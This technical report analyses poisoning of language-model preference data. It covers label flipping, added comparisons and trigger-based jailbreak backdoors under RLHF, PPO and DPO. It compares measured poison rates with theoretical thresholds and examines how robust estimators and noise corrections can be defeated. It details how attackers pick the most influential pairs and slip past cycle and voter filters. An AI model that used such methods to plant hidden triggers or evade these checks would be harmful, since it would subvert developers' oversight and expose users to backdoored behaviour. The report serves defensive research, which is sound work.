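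The distance to the target isn't a sensitive measure of success, because it changed only mildly when a poor setting stopped the slower algorithm from finding the right flips. The paper suggests that different sets of flips lead to similar policies when the training subset is small. The tests show that an attacker can find a small set of flips if one exists, but not how many flips it would take to reach a target chosen for its behaviour.

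### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who adds new comparisons without changing the honest data. They also assume the attacker can write a pair of responses with any feature difference, which is a strong assumption for real text. They study linear reward models and log-linear DPO, and they include no experiments.

An added comparison with feature difference u, labelled in favour of the first response, pushes the weights by $\sigma(-\theta^{\dagger\top}u)\,u$ when they are at the target. Let $x=\theta^{\dagger\top}u$. Measured along θ†, the push is

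$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}\le 0.278.$$

The maximum occurs at x of about 1.28, where the target reward function gives the false label a probability of 78%. The pull is weaker at smaller x because the responses differ too little, and at larger x because the target reward function already predicts the false label with confidence. An earlier example showed that an extreme comparison can pull strongly on the honest weights, but this pull fades as the weights approach the target.

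In the example, the honest labels' push against the target, measured the same way, is 392 × log 2, or about 272. To cancel it, the attacker must either add 976 comparisons or flip 224 labels. Each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one, so its effect doesn't fade near the target. This calculation leaves out any penalty on the size of the weights.

For a reward model whose training includes the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, followed by reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most

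$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert}{0.278}\right\rceil$$

added comparisons when each prompt gets a single response, where $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons. The first term is the cost of overcoming the penalty, and the second allows for the strongest possible opposition from the honest labels. With λ = 1, target weights of length 1 and 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound is about 72,000. This is more than seven false comparisons for every honest one, but it is only an upper limit. If the honest data already favour the target, the attacker may need none.

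If reinforcement learning has no penalty for leaving the reference model, the language model always chooses the response with the highest reward. The attacker then only has to make the intended response win by a margin for every prompt. The upper bound still grows linearly with the amount of clean data, and it also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses.

For DPO with no clean data, the number of false comparisons is about

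$$\frac{\lambda}{0.278}\,\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

apart from rounding and a correction for the allowed error. Doubling the distance from the reference model makes the attack four times as expensive. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 requires about 360 false comparisons and a distance of 20 about 1,440. The cost comes entirely from the penalty on the distance between the weights, which the standard DPO loss doesn't include.

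With clean data, the upper bound for DPO also grows linearly with $\bar n$. The lower bound falls as $\bar n$ grows, because it equals the result for an empty dataset minus $\bar n$. If the empty-dataset result is 360 and there are 1,000 clean comparisons, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes this work as showing that the number of added pairs must grow linearly with the original dataset, but the general bounds don't prove that. The number does grow linearly if the dataset grows while the share of honest labels that oppose the target stays the same. Doubling every count in the example doubles the required additions to about 1,950.

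Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to a separate reward model as the target moves farther from the reference model. Their theorem compares the lower bound for DPO with the upper bound for reward models, so it is uninformative when the DPO bound is negative. Avoiding that requires a distant target or a small clean dataset.

### Rankings contain redundant pairs

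None of the three papers treats k-way labels. The arguments below extend their results to rankings and are inferences, not published theorems.

Full breaking always creates the kind of redundancy found in the example. The feature differences from a ranking of k responses span at most k−1 dimensions, so the labels of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine can change in 28 independent ways without affecting the fitted weights. This happens even when the model has more features than there are pairs. A hundred rankings of nine give 3,600 pairs, fewer than the 4,096 features of LLaMA-2-7B, but their feature differences span at most 800 dimensions. The feature differences of 3,600 separate pairs could all be independent, which would rule out an attack that changes fewer labels.

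Redundancy also weakens the certificate based on μ. Any three responses form a triangle in feature space, and the smallest angle of a triangle is at most 60 degrees. Two of the feature differences therefore have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so μ is at least 0.5 in any dataset built by breaking rankings into pairs. If each shift has length at most 1 and the attacker must cancel a gradient of length 10, the certificate can never rule out an attack that uses 14 flips.

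### A false ranking must still be an order

The attacker can't use this redundancy freely, because each annotator's labels must form a single ranking of the responses. Suppose the 210 labels for each pair in the example come from 210 rankings of A, B and C. In the attack that changes the fewest labels when each pair is treated separately, every annotator prefers C to A. An annotator who ranks C above A can place A above B or B above C, but not both. These two preferences can occur at most 210 times in total across the 210 rankings, but the attack requires 224, so no set of rankings can produce its labels.

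The number of changes needed now depends on whether we count pairs or rankings. If the honest rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, 80 are A, B, C; 40 are A, C, B; 48 are B, A, C; and the remaining 42 are split among the other three orders. The table shows the fewest changes needed to reach the same target weights with full breaking.

| Attack | Pairs changed | Rankings changed |
|---|---|---|
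| Any pair can change separately | 224 | not applicable |
| Rankings, with as few changed pairs as possible | 232 | 160 |
| Rankings, with as few changed rankings as possible | 288 | 104 |

The attacker can change the fewest pairs by making small changes to many rankings. Changing the fewest rankings still requires 104 annotators, almost half of the total, to submit the order C, B, A. The number of changed rankings is more relevant for dishonest annotators, because they can falsify a whole ranking as easily as one pair.

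The restriction is stricter when each list has only one annotator, as is typical of preference data. Under full breaking, a ranking affects the fitted weights only through the number of pairs each response wins. In a ranking of nine responses, the first wins eight, the second seven, and so on down to zero, so two different orders always assign these numbers differently. If the responses' features are otherwise unrelated, no false ranking can have exactly the same effect as another, and the 28 redundant dimensions don't reduce the number of labels the attacker must change. Only features shared between prompts can reduce that number.

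The convex formulation extends to rankings if each annotator's label can be a mixture of orders. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible orders, and the condition for reaching the target is still linear in them. This holds for full breaking and for the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Each possible order adds an unknown, so solving the program directly is practical only for short lists. With one whole ranking per list, the attacker again faces a combinatorial search, and none of the three papers gives the minimum change needed in that case.

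## Do the theoretical thresholds match the poison rates that work on language models?

The theoretical thresholds are higher than the poison rates that work on language models, but the two don't contradict each other. With the best possible method, rank aggregation can withstand an attacker who controls just under a quarter of the compared pairs at each item, or just under half of the voters. Attacks on language models usually succeed in experiments with 0.5% to 10% of the preference pairs. The thresholds measure the attacker's share of the evidence about each item, whereas the experiments report the attacker's share of the whole dataset. An attacker with a tiny share of the dataset can still supply all the evidence about a trigger that honest annotators never use.

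### A reward model poisoned with 212 pairs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a language model answer any harmful request that ends with a secret trigger word, while still refusing such requests without it. They used about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which annotators chose the less harmful of two responses. In a random subset of these comparisons, they added the trigger to the prompt and reversed the label. Several later papers copy this set-up.

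They trained reward models based on LLaMA-2 and tested them on about 2,200 new pairs with and without the trigger. The table shows how often the reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher.

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
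| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, poisoning 0.5% of the data cut accuracy with the trigger from about 75% to 44%, and poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within two points of the unpoisoned model even at 10%, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack. The paper says in one place that the 212 poisoned pairs are 0.05% of the data, but it also gives 4,253 pairs as 10%, which makes 212 pairs 0.5%.

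Accuracy with the trigger levels off because even a complete reversal leaves some pairs ranked correctly. If a reward model ranks about 74% of ordinary pairs correctly and reverses every preference when the trigger appears, it still ranks about 26% correctly. At 10% poison, the smaller model was within about a percentage point of that minimum, so more poison could hardly have lowered its accuracy further.

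### From the reward model to the language model

The attack was much less effective on the trained language models. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train language models on the poisoned rewards. They generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with an unpoisoned reward model. For both model sizes, the trigger began to work at a poison rate of 5% and worked better at 10%. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO made two passes over the prompts. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that attack had little effect on other topics.

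In PPO, the attacker no longer writes or labels the answers, so the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model produces one in response to a prompt with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts for PPO, so at a poisoning rate of 5%, one prompt in 20 contained the trigger. With new prompts from a trusted source, the trigger would never appear in this stage.

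*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested the stages separately on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Poisoning only the reward model's preference data, even at 5%, had no meaningful effect after PPO on the smallest Qwen3. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning (90 examples) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time, but clean PPO then reduced this to almost zero. The attack succeeded when the researchers poisoned both stages.

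This supports the explanation that the language model must already be able to produce the answers the attacker wants to reward. It also casts doubt on 5% as a threshold for poisoned preferences alone, because Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned responses in the fine-tuning data. They write that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too, but this is hard to reconcile with the newer result.

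DPO avoids the problem because it trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs. In the same newer experiments, poisoning 2% of the pairs alone made the trigger work every time. With about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples added, poisoning 1% of the pairs worked almost as well.

### The same rate with very different results

An attacker who chooses which pairs to poison may need far fewer of them. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning selected ones, using the same harmlessness data. To select pairs, they trained a model with DPO on clean data and picked those in which it most strongly preferred the chosen response. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data.

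| Poisoned pairs | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Selected | 2.28 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs had about as much effect as poisoning a random 4%. But this result depends on long training. After two passes, the rating for 0.5% selected pairs was 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random ones. The selected attack at 0.5% was also somewhat weaker than the random attack at 4% when scored by an unpoisoned reward model. The random attack's results drop when the poison rate rises from 4% to 5%, which suggests that differences of half a point could be noise.

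The attacker also needs access to the clean dataset and a similar model. The pairs selected for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those selected for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Selection also doesn't help in every setting. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the largest gaps in harmfulness, the attack was slightly weaker than with random pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 49% for the selected pairs and 43% for random ones.

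Success also varies between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 language models with DPO. In one group of tests, they left the supervised fine-tuning data clean and poisoned 3% of the pairs to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a prompt contained the trigger. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model mentioned each subject than an unpoisoned one did.

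| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

At the same rate and with the same trigger, Llama-2-7B almost always mentioned Trump but rarely mentioned Tesla. Model size doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama-2-13B was much more resistant than Llama-2-7B, while the 14B Qwen model was very vulnerable. Fu and colleagues also report that the size of the effect has a log-linear relationship with the poison rate, so it grows gradually instead of starting at a threshold.

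Wu and colleagues adapted the same training pipeline and poisoned 10% of the pairs. Even at that rate, the preferences their models learned carried over only partly to answers to new prompts.

The number of poisoned examples is a poor predictor of an attack's success rate, even when the model and the intended behaviour are fixed. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (*Pick Your Poison*, 2026) studied supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B. In three tests, they kept the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which examples they poisoned. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. In a test where the model learned to refuse harmless requests, nine random poisoned examples among 900 clean ones gave an average success rate of 20%, while nine selected examples gave 80%.

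The examples work in combination. In a smaller version of that test, the researchers built sets of four by adding one example at a time. The best set succeeded 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never succeeded. The researchers chose the smallest number of examples that had a noticeable effect, which makes the choice of examples especially important. Good and bad examples would average out more among 212 random pairs. The researchers also didn't test preference data, so the range of 3% to 80% may not apply to reward models.

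### Thresholds and measured rates compared

Most of these attacks use a trigger. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, instead tried to make a language model praise or criticise a company or group in ordinary answers. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a set of 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, or 2,000 poisoned pairs to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model was trained on those answers.

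In the table, "pairs" means preference pairs and the rate is always the attacker's share. The first three rows come from rank aggregation.

| Source | Unit | Attacker's aim | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, any method | Compared pairs at each item | Hide the true scores | 25% | Above this rate, some attack makes the scores unidentifiable |
| Agarwal and colleagues, efficient filter | Compared pairs at each item | Hide the true scores | At most 0.8% | Proven recovery up to this rate |
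| Datar and colleagues, any method | Voters | Keep the scores inaccurate | 50% | From this rate on, no method is reliably accurate |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Pairs | Prefer harmful responses with a trigger | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr, after PPO | Pairs | Harmful answers with a trigger | 5% | Answers with the trigger become clearly more harmful |
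| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO only | Pairs | Harmful answers with a trigger | 2% | 100% of answers with the trigger are harmful |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | Pairs | Harmful answers with a trigger | 0.5% | GPT-4 rates harm at 3.4 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Pairs | Harmful answers in general | 25% selected or 50% random | The two attacks have about the same effect |
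| Fu and colleagues | Pairs | Mention a subject with a trigger | 3% | Average rise of 0.7 to 82 points in the models above |
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs | Produce the attacker's chosen kind of answer to new prompts | 10% | Success rises, but the learned preference carries over only partly |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added pairs | Praise or criticise a name, no trigger | 1% or 4.6% | At least 10% of answers in 18 of 24 cases |
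| Muhamed and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Refuse, comply or output a command with a trigger | 0.5% to 5% | 3% to 80% of answers with the trigger |

These language-model experiments give poison rates as shares of the data, but we can convert them to numbers of annotators. With about 40 contractors, as for InstructGPT, one dishonest contractor with an average workload could supply about 2.5% of the data, five times the share that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model. Two could supply the 5% that worked after PPO. The theoretical threshold for voters would allow 19 of the 40 contractors to be dishonest. However, that result requires many annotators to judge the same pairs, and preference datasets often have only one annotator per pair.

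### A local majority

Even in rank aggregation, an attacker may need to corrupt only a tiny share of the dataset. In the earlier example with two groups of 50 items, rewriting 1% of the pairs was enough, because that 1% made up half of the pairs linking the groups.

A trigger gives the attacker an even larger share of the relevant pairs. In Rando and Tramèr's data, the attacker supplied 212 pairs with the trigger, 0.5% of the total, and none of the other 42,325 pairs contained it. The reward model could therefore learn what the trigger means only from the attacker's pairs.

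A simple linear model shows why the honest pairs don't help. Suppose the reward for a harmless response exceeds the reward for a harmful one by a without the trigger and by a + c with it. Honest annotators choose the harmless response three times in four, so a is log 3, about 1.10. The attacker reverses the labels on the pairs with the trigger, so the harmless response wins only 53 of those 212 comparisons. The best fit is then

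$$a+c=-\log 3,\qquad c=-2\log 3\approx-2.20.$$

The honest pairs determine a but provide no evidence about c, so ten times as many would leave c unchanged. Under the directional majority condition derived earlier, only the pairs with the trigger vary in the direction of c, and the attacker controls all of them. A developer would need at least 213 honest pairs with the same trigger to restore an honest majority, and wouldn't know which trigger to use.

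By this count, a single poisoned pair would make c unidentifiable. The experiments therefore measure how many examples a neural network needs to learn the attacker's rule and apply it to new prompts, rather than the theoretical threshold. With 212 pairs, the 7B reward model had learned only part of the rule, since its accuracy with the trigger was still well above the floor of about 26%.

### Single labels and ordinary training

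The threshold of one quarter also assumes unlimited labels on every pair, while a reward model usually gets one.

Suppose honest annotators prefer the harmless response in 75% of pairs, and an attacker without a trigger wants the reward model to score both responses equally. If the attacker flips only labels that favour the harmless response, reaching a tie takes 25% of all labels. Random flips are less efficient because some turn a harmful preference into a harmless one, so the attacker would have to flip half of all labels. The resemblance to the thresholds of one quarter and one half in rank aggregation is a coincidence, because the 25% figure depends on the assumed agreement rate of 75%.

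Poisoning also does damage long before it produces a tie, because ordinary training has no way to discard false labels. If the attacker flips 10% of all labels, choosing only ones that favoured the harmless response, that response's share falls from 75% to 65% and the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62. With unlimited labels per pair, the best possible method could recover 1.10 exactly despite the same share of corrupted pairs, as long as honest pairs had a majority in every direction.

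Finding that best method can take too much computation to be practical. The efficient filter by Agarwal and colleagues has been proven to work only for poison rates up to 0.8%, which is close to the lowest rates at which poisoning has worked on language models. Much of the apparent gap between theory and experiment therefore exists because no one knows how to guarantee efficiently what is possible in principle.

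### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than the rate?

If clean data provide no evidence about the trigger, adding more of them shouldn't protect a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

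They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack's success as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples. This shows that unrelated clean data offer little protection, as the linear model predicts, but it doesn't test whether more relevant clean data would help.

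The linear model also predicts when the rate should matter. Suppose there are m poisoned examples among N, each pulls on c with strength g, and training uses batches of B examples and a learning rate η. Early in training, before c has changed much, one pass over the data moves c by about

$$\frac{\eta\,m\,g}{B}.$$

The size of the dataset cancels out because, with more clean data, each batch contains less poison on average but training takes proportionally more steps. If every step instead uses the whole dataset and the number of steps T is fixed, the movement is ηTmg/N, so adding clean data weakens the attack.

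An experiment by Muhamed and colleagues fits this calculation, although the connection is this report's inference, not their explanation. They doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples the same. When every training step used the whole dataset, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. With small batches, it still reached 71% in some runs, although results varied widely.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger, even though that text didn't contain it. The linear model doesn't explain this, but in a neural network, clean examples can change parameters that the trigger depends on.

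Nobody appears to have properly tested, on preference data, whether the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues didn't, and they write that earlier studies of preference poisoning hadn't examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Raising the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned pairs, so researchers can't tell from the result which of the two matters.

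Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that in PPO the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Two passes at 3% gave the language model more encounters with poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but had a weaker effect. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the 3% reward model was less thoroughly poisoned. A better test would keep 212 poisoned pairs and increase the clean pairs from 42,000 to 420,000. The linear model predicts that this would barely change the reward model. The result after PPO is harder to predict, because the trigger would appear in only one prompt in 2,000.

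More recent pretraining results also show that a small amount of poison isn't always enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all three stages. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The researchers ran each setting only once, and these figures don't separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the number of poisoned documents.

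### When low rates should fail

Poisoning a small share of all the labels should fail when many honest labels contradict the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a model to be harmful in general has to outweigh nearly every comparison in a harmlessness dataset. The simple calculation above predicts that this takes about 25% of the labels if the attacker chooses them well and 50% if they are chosen at random.

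Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same two figures. When they flipped labels without adding a trigger, flipping a selected 25% had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Even their random attacks with a trigger worked much better than selected attacks without one. This is the best evidence that broad aims need high rates, but the exact match could be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores differences between pairs. Researchers who test general damage to preferences also tend to use high rates. For example, *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, flips 10% to 40% of labels without a trigger.

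The attacks in *Best-of-Venom* applied to all prompts and needed only 1% or 4.6% of the pairs, which seems to contradict the prediction. In ten of the twelve cases where the aim was praise, at least 95% of the language model's answers contained the intended message. But honest annotators rarely compare an answer that praises Shell with one that doesn't mention it, so the attacker supplied most of the relevant comparisons, just as with a trigger. An attack's success depends on how much honest evidence opposes its aim, rather than on how many prompts the aim covers.

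The reward models in that experiment fit this explanation. On the helpfulness data, an unpoisoned reward model rated an answer with the intended praise above the original preferred answer 31% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72%. On the Stanford data the change was smaller, from 62% to 91%, because the unpoisoned model already tended to rate the attacker's well-written answers higher.

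Criticism was harder to teach than praise, and in five cases it appeared in no more than 3% of answers. Conflict with the honest labels doesn't fully explain this. On the Stanford data, the unpoisoned reward model scored critical answers slightly higher than praise, yet three of the five failures occurred there. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that attacks always succeeded if the fine-tuned language model already produced the intended message in more than 5.3% of its answers. As with PPO, the reward model can only promote answers that the language model generates.

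The earlier experiment with longer answers is an intermediate case. Nearly every comparison contains evidence about length, but the honest labels in that dataset only slightly favoured shorter answers, so flipping 5% of the pairs was enough to shift the balance towards longer ones. Even a large amount of honest data offers little protection when its labels only slightly favour the opposite of what the attacker wants.

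In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against the view that broad aims need high poison rates. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to find the pairs with the strongest contrast in safety. Flipping the labels on a small share of these pairs substantially lowered the reward models' safety scores, with little effect on their scores for ordinary conversation. The attack had no trigger, and most of the clean data worked against it.

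One possible explanation is that the selected pairs had influence far out of proportion to their number, because the responses differed so much in safety. The experiment also measured only reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that much of an attack's effect can disappear when a language model is trained on a poisoned reward model. Still, a low poison rate doesn't rule out broad damage to a reward model when the attacker can choose the most informative pairs.

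## Which robust estimators still work for reward models?

None of the robust estimators from rank aggregation works unchanged on ordinary preference data. The cycle and voter filters need many annotators to judge the same responses, but usually only one annotator judges each list of responses. Newer losses for learned functions don't need this overlap and can correct random errors, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can defeat them. In some tests, the defended model ended up further from the honest result than an undefended one.

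### One false ranking contains no cycle

The cycle filter by Agarwal and colleagues checks for contradictions among compared pairs, and it provably recovers the scores if few enough pairs at each item are corrupt. Suppose four responses have the true order A, B, C, D, and a dishonest annotator submits D, C, B, A. Full breaking turns this ranking into six false pairs, which form four triangles. None of the triangles contains a contradiction, because pairs from a single ranking are always consistent, even if the ranking is false. The filter's usual test, which multiplies the odds around a cycle, can't be calculated here because with one vote per pair, all the odds are zero or infinite.

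Now a second annotator ranks the same four responses honestly. Each pair has one vote in each direction, so all the odds are 1, and so is their product around every triangle. The four responses look equally good, and the filter again finds nothing wrong, even though the first annotator's complete reversal misreported every pair.

A smaller lie leaves some evidence, but not enough to show which labels are false. Suppose the dishonest annotator only moves the last response to first place and submits D, A, B, C. The two annotators agree on the three pairs among A, B and C, and disagree on the three that include D. A common way to avoid infinite odds is to add half a vote to each side. The odds are then 2.5 to 0.5, or 5, where the annotators agree, and 1 where they disagree.

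| Triangle | Odds around it | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 × 5 × 1/5 | 5 |
| A, B, D | 5 × 1 × 1 | 5 |
| A, C, D | 5 × 1 × 1 | 5 |
| B, C, D | 5 × 1 × 1 | 5 |

All four triangles look equally inconsistent, although every label in the first one is honest. This is because sampling error with two votes per pair is as large as the error that dishonest labeling introduces.

The difference would be detectable with more votes. Suppose the responses are of similar quality and the false labels double the product of the odds around a triangle. If each pair has its own voters, that change reaches two standard errors at about 100 votes per pair. If annotators rank whole lists instead, about 33 per list would be enough, because no single ranking contains a cycle and the estimate is therefore less noisy. With 33 rankings per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would have covered about 1,000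 prompts.

### Checks across prompts

Even with 33 annotators per list, the cycle filter can only compare responses to the same prompt, but a linear reward model allows checks between prompts that have no responses in common. Suppose three prompts have two responses each. The first pair differs by one unit of feature A and the second by one unit of feature B, while in the third, one response has one more unit of both. If the response with more of the feature wins two times in three on the first two prompts, both features have a weight of log 2, and the response with more of both should win 80% of the time on the third. If it wins only 20% of the time, at least one of the three win rates is false.

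If the reward is linear in d features, the feature differences of any d+1 comparisons are linearly dependent, so N comparisons give at least N−d independent consistency checks. A cycle in the comparison graph is the special case in which the feature differences add up to zero. This is a calculation for linear rewards, not a published filter. The checks still need win rates instead of single votes, and a model flexible enough to fit any labels leaves no checks.

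### What overlap between annotators would cost

The voter filter by Datar and colleagues has a panel of voters compare one item with all its neighbours, then removes voters whose totals are far from the panel's median. It tolerates any hostile minority. But when a list has only one annotator, that annotator's total is the median, so the filter can never remove them.

The theorem requires at least $18\,d_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ voters on each panel, where hostile voters make up at most (1−ε)/2 of the total and no item has more than $d_{\max}$ neighbours. In a list of nine responses, each response has eight neighbours. If up to a quarter of the annotators could be hostile, ε is 1/2 and the panel needs 576 people. Even a panel of that size wouldn't give a guarantee for such a short list, because the filter's accuracy depends on each item having many neighbours. With the theorem's constants, the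 stated probability of success is above zero only for lists of about 350 responses or more.

A simpler and cheaper option is to give every annotator some of the same lists. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had all ranked the same 50 lists, the extra rankings would have taken about 6% of the labelling budget. An annotator who reversed every ranking would be easy to spot, since they would agree with honest colleagues on about 27% of pairs instead of 73%.

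A more careful attacker who reversed only one ranking in twenty would be much harder to catch, because the agreement rate would fall only from 72.6% to 70.3%. It takes about 1,560 independent comparisons for that drop to reach two standard errors. Fifty lists of nine give 1,800 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are strongly related, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 1,800 independent comparisons. An attacker who lies only when a trigger appears would pass the test unless the shared lists contained the trigger.

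With a linear reward model, a developer could compare annotators even if they judged different responses. The developer could add up how strongly each annotator's labels push on each weight, then look for annotators whose totals are far from the median. Honest annotators' totals would be comparable only if the developer assigned prompts at random and each annotator supplied many more labels than there are features. InstructGPT's contractors ranked about 830 lists each on average, which might be enough for ten features but not for 4,096.

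If the trigger were one of the features, only the attacker's labels would affect its weight, so the attacker would stand out. An honest annotator who was the only one to label prompts in Portuguese would stand out too. Datar and colleagues partly avoid mistaking honest voters for attackers, because their filter keeps voters who behave oddly but barely affect the scores. They warn that the filter may not suit ranking methods other than Rank Centrality, so a version for reward models would need its own measure of the damage an annotator does.

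### Allowing ties in the consensus

Some robust methods work with whole rankings instead of pairs. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023), Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues study the Kemeny median, the order that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences. Their breakdown function gives the smallest share of the rankings an attacker must change to flip a given share of the pairs in the median. In one four-item example, changing less than 5% of the rankings was enough to flip more than half of the pairs.

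The Kemeny median is fragile when items are nearly tied, because it has to put one of them first. Goibert and colleagues therefore allow ties with a method called Downward Merge, which starts with the median and merges neighbouring items if every pair in the merged group is close enough to an even split. Suppose two annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D, and a third submits D, A, B, C. The median is A, B, C, D. If the method can merge pairs with win rates between 30% and 70%, it ties C with D, because two of the three annotators prefer C. It can't tie A with D, because that would also tie A with B, and all three annotators prefer A to B.

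In experiments with four items, merging made the consensus much harder to change when two items were nearly tied, with little loss of accuracy. Merging also helped on random Plackett–Luce distributions. The choice of threshold matters because a method that ties everything cannot be attacked but provides no information.

A developer would need several rankings of each list to use Downward Merge on preference data. Leaving out pairs on which annotators are evenly split is easy, and InstructGPT's developers already dropped ties. But doing so protects the comparisons that matter least to a reward model, because an attacker who wants a very bad response to outscore a good one targets a pair that honest annotators don't consider close.

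### Giving all rankings less weight

CoarsenRank needs only one ranking per annotator. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, assume that the observed rankings are close to data that would fit the Plackett–Luce model, without specifying what went wrong. They derive an approximation that raises the likelihood of every ranking to the same power,

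$$\tau=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+N},$$

where N is the number of rankings and α is smaller when the expected mismatch is larger. The N rankings then carry as much evidence as Nτ ordinary ones, which is always less than α. With α = 1,000, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would count as about 970.

This makes the method less confident but doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the evidence. If 5% of the rankings are false, they still have 5% of the weight. Multiplying the whole log-likelihood by τ doesn't change where it peaks, so the scores change only because the prior counts for more. Applied to a reward model, the method would amount to stronger regularisation, which, as explained earlier, doesn't restore the true rewards.

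Pan and colleagues tested CoarsenRank on four real datasets without an attacker, and it improved on the ordinary Plackett–Luce fit in all four. In one dataset, 5,000 people each ranked ten of 100 kinds of sushi. The reference order for that test came from an ordinary Plackett–Luce fit, so that result is weak evidence. Two older methods, which estimate each annotator's reliability, did very well on the one dataset where every annotator supplied at least 60 labels, but helped only marginally where annotators supplied few. This supports the view that a developer needs many labels per annotator to judge who is reliable.

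### Correcting random flips can strengthen an attack

Defences against random errors can fail badly against chosen flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a noise-corrected version of DPO in 2024, and Yang and colleagues tested it against attacks. Let z be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z). If each label flips at random with a known probability ε, the corrected loss is

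$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

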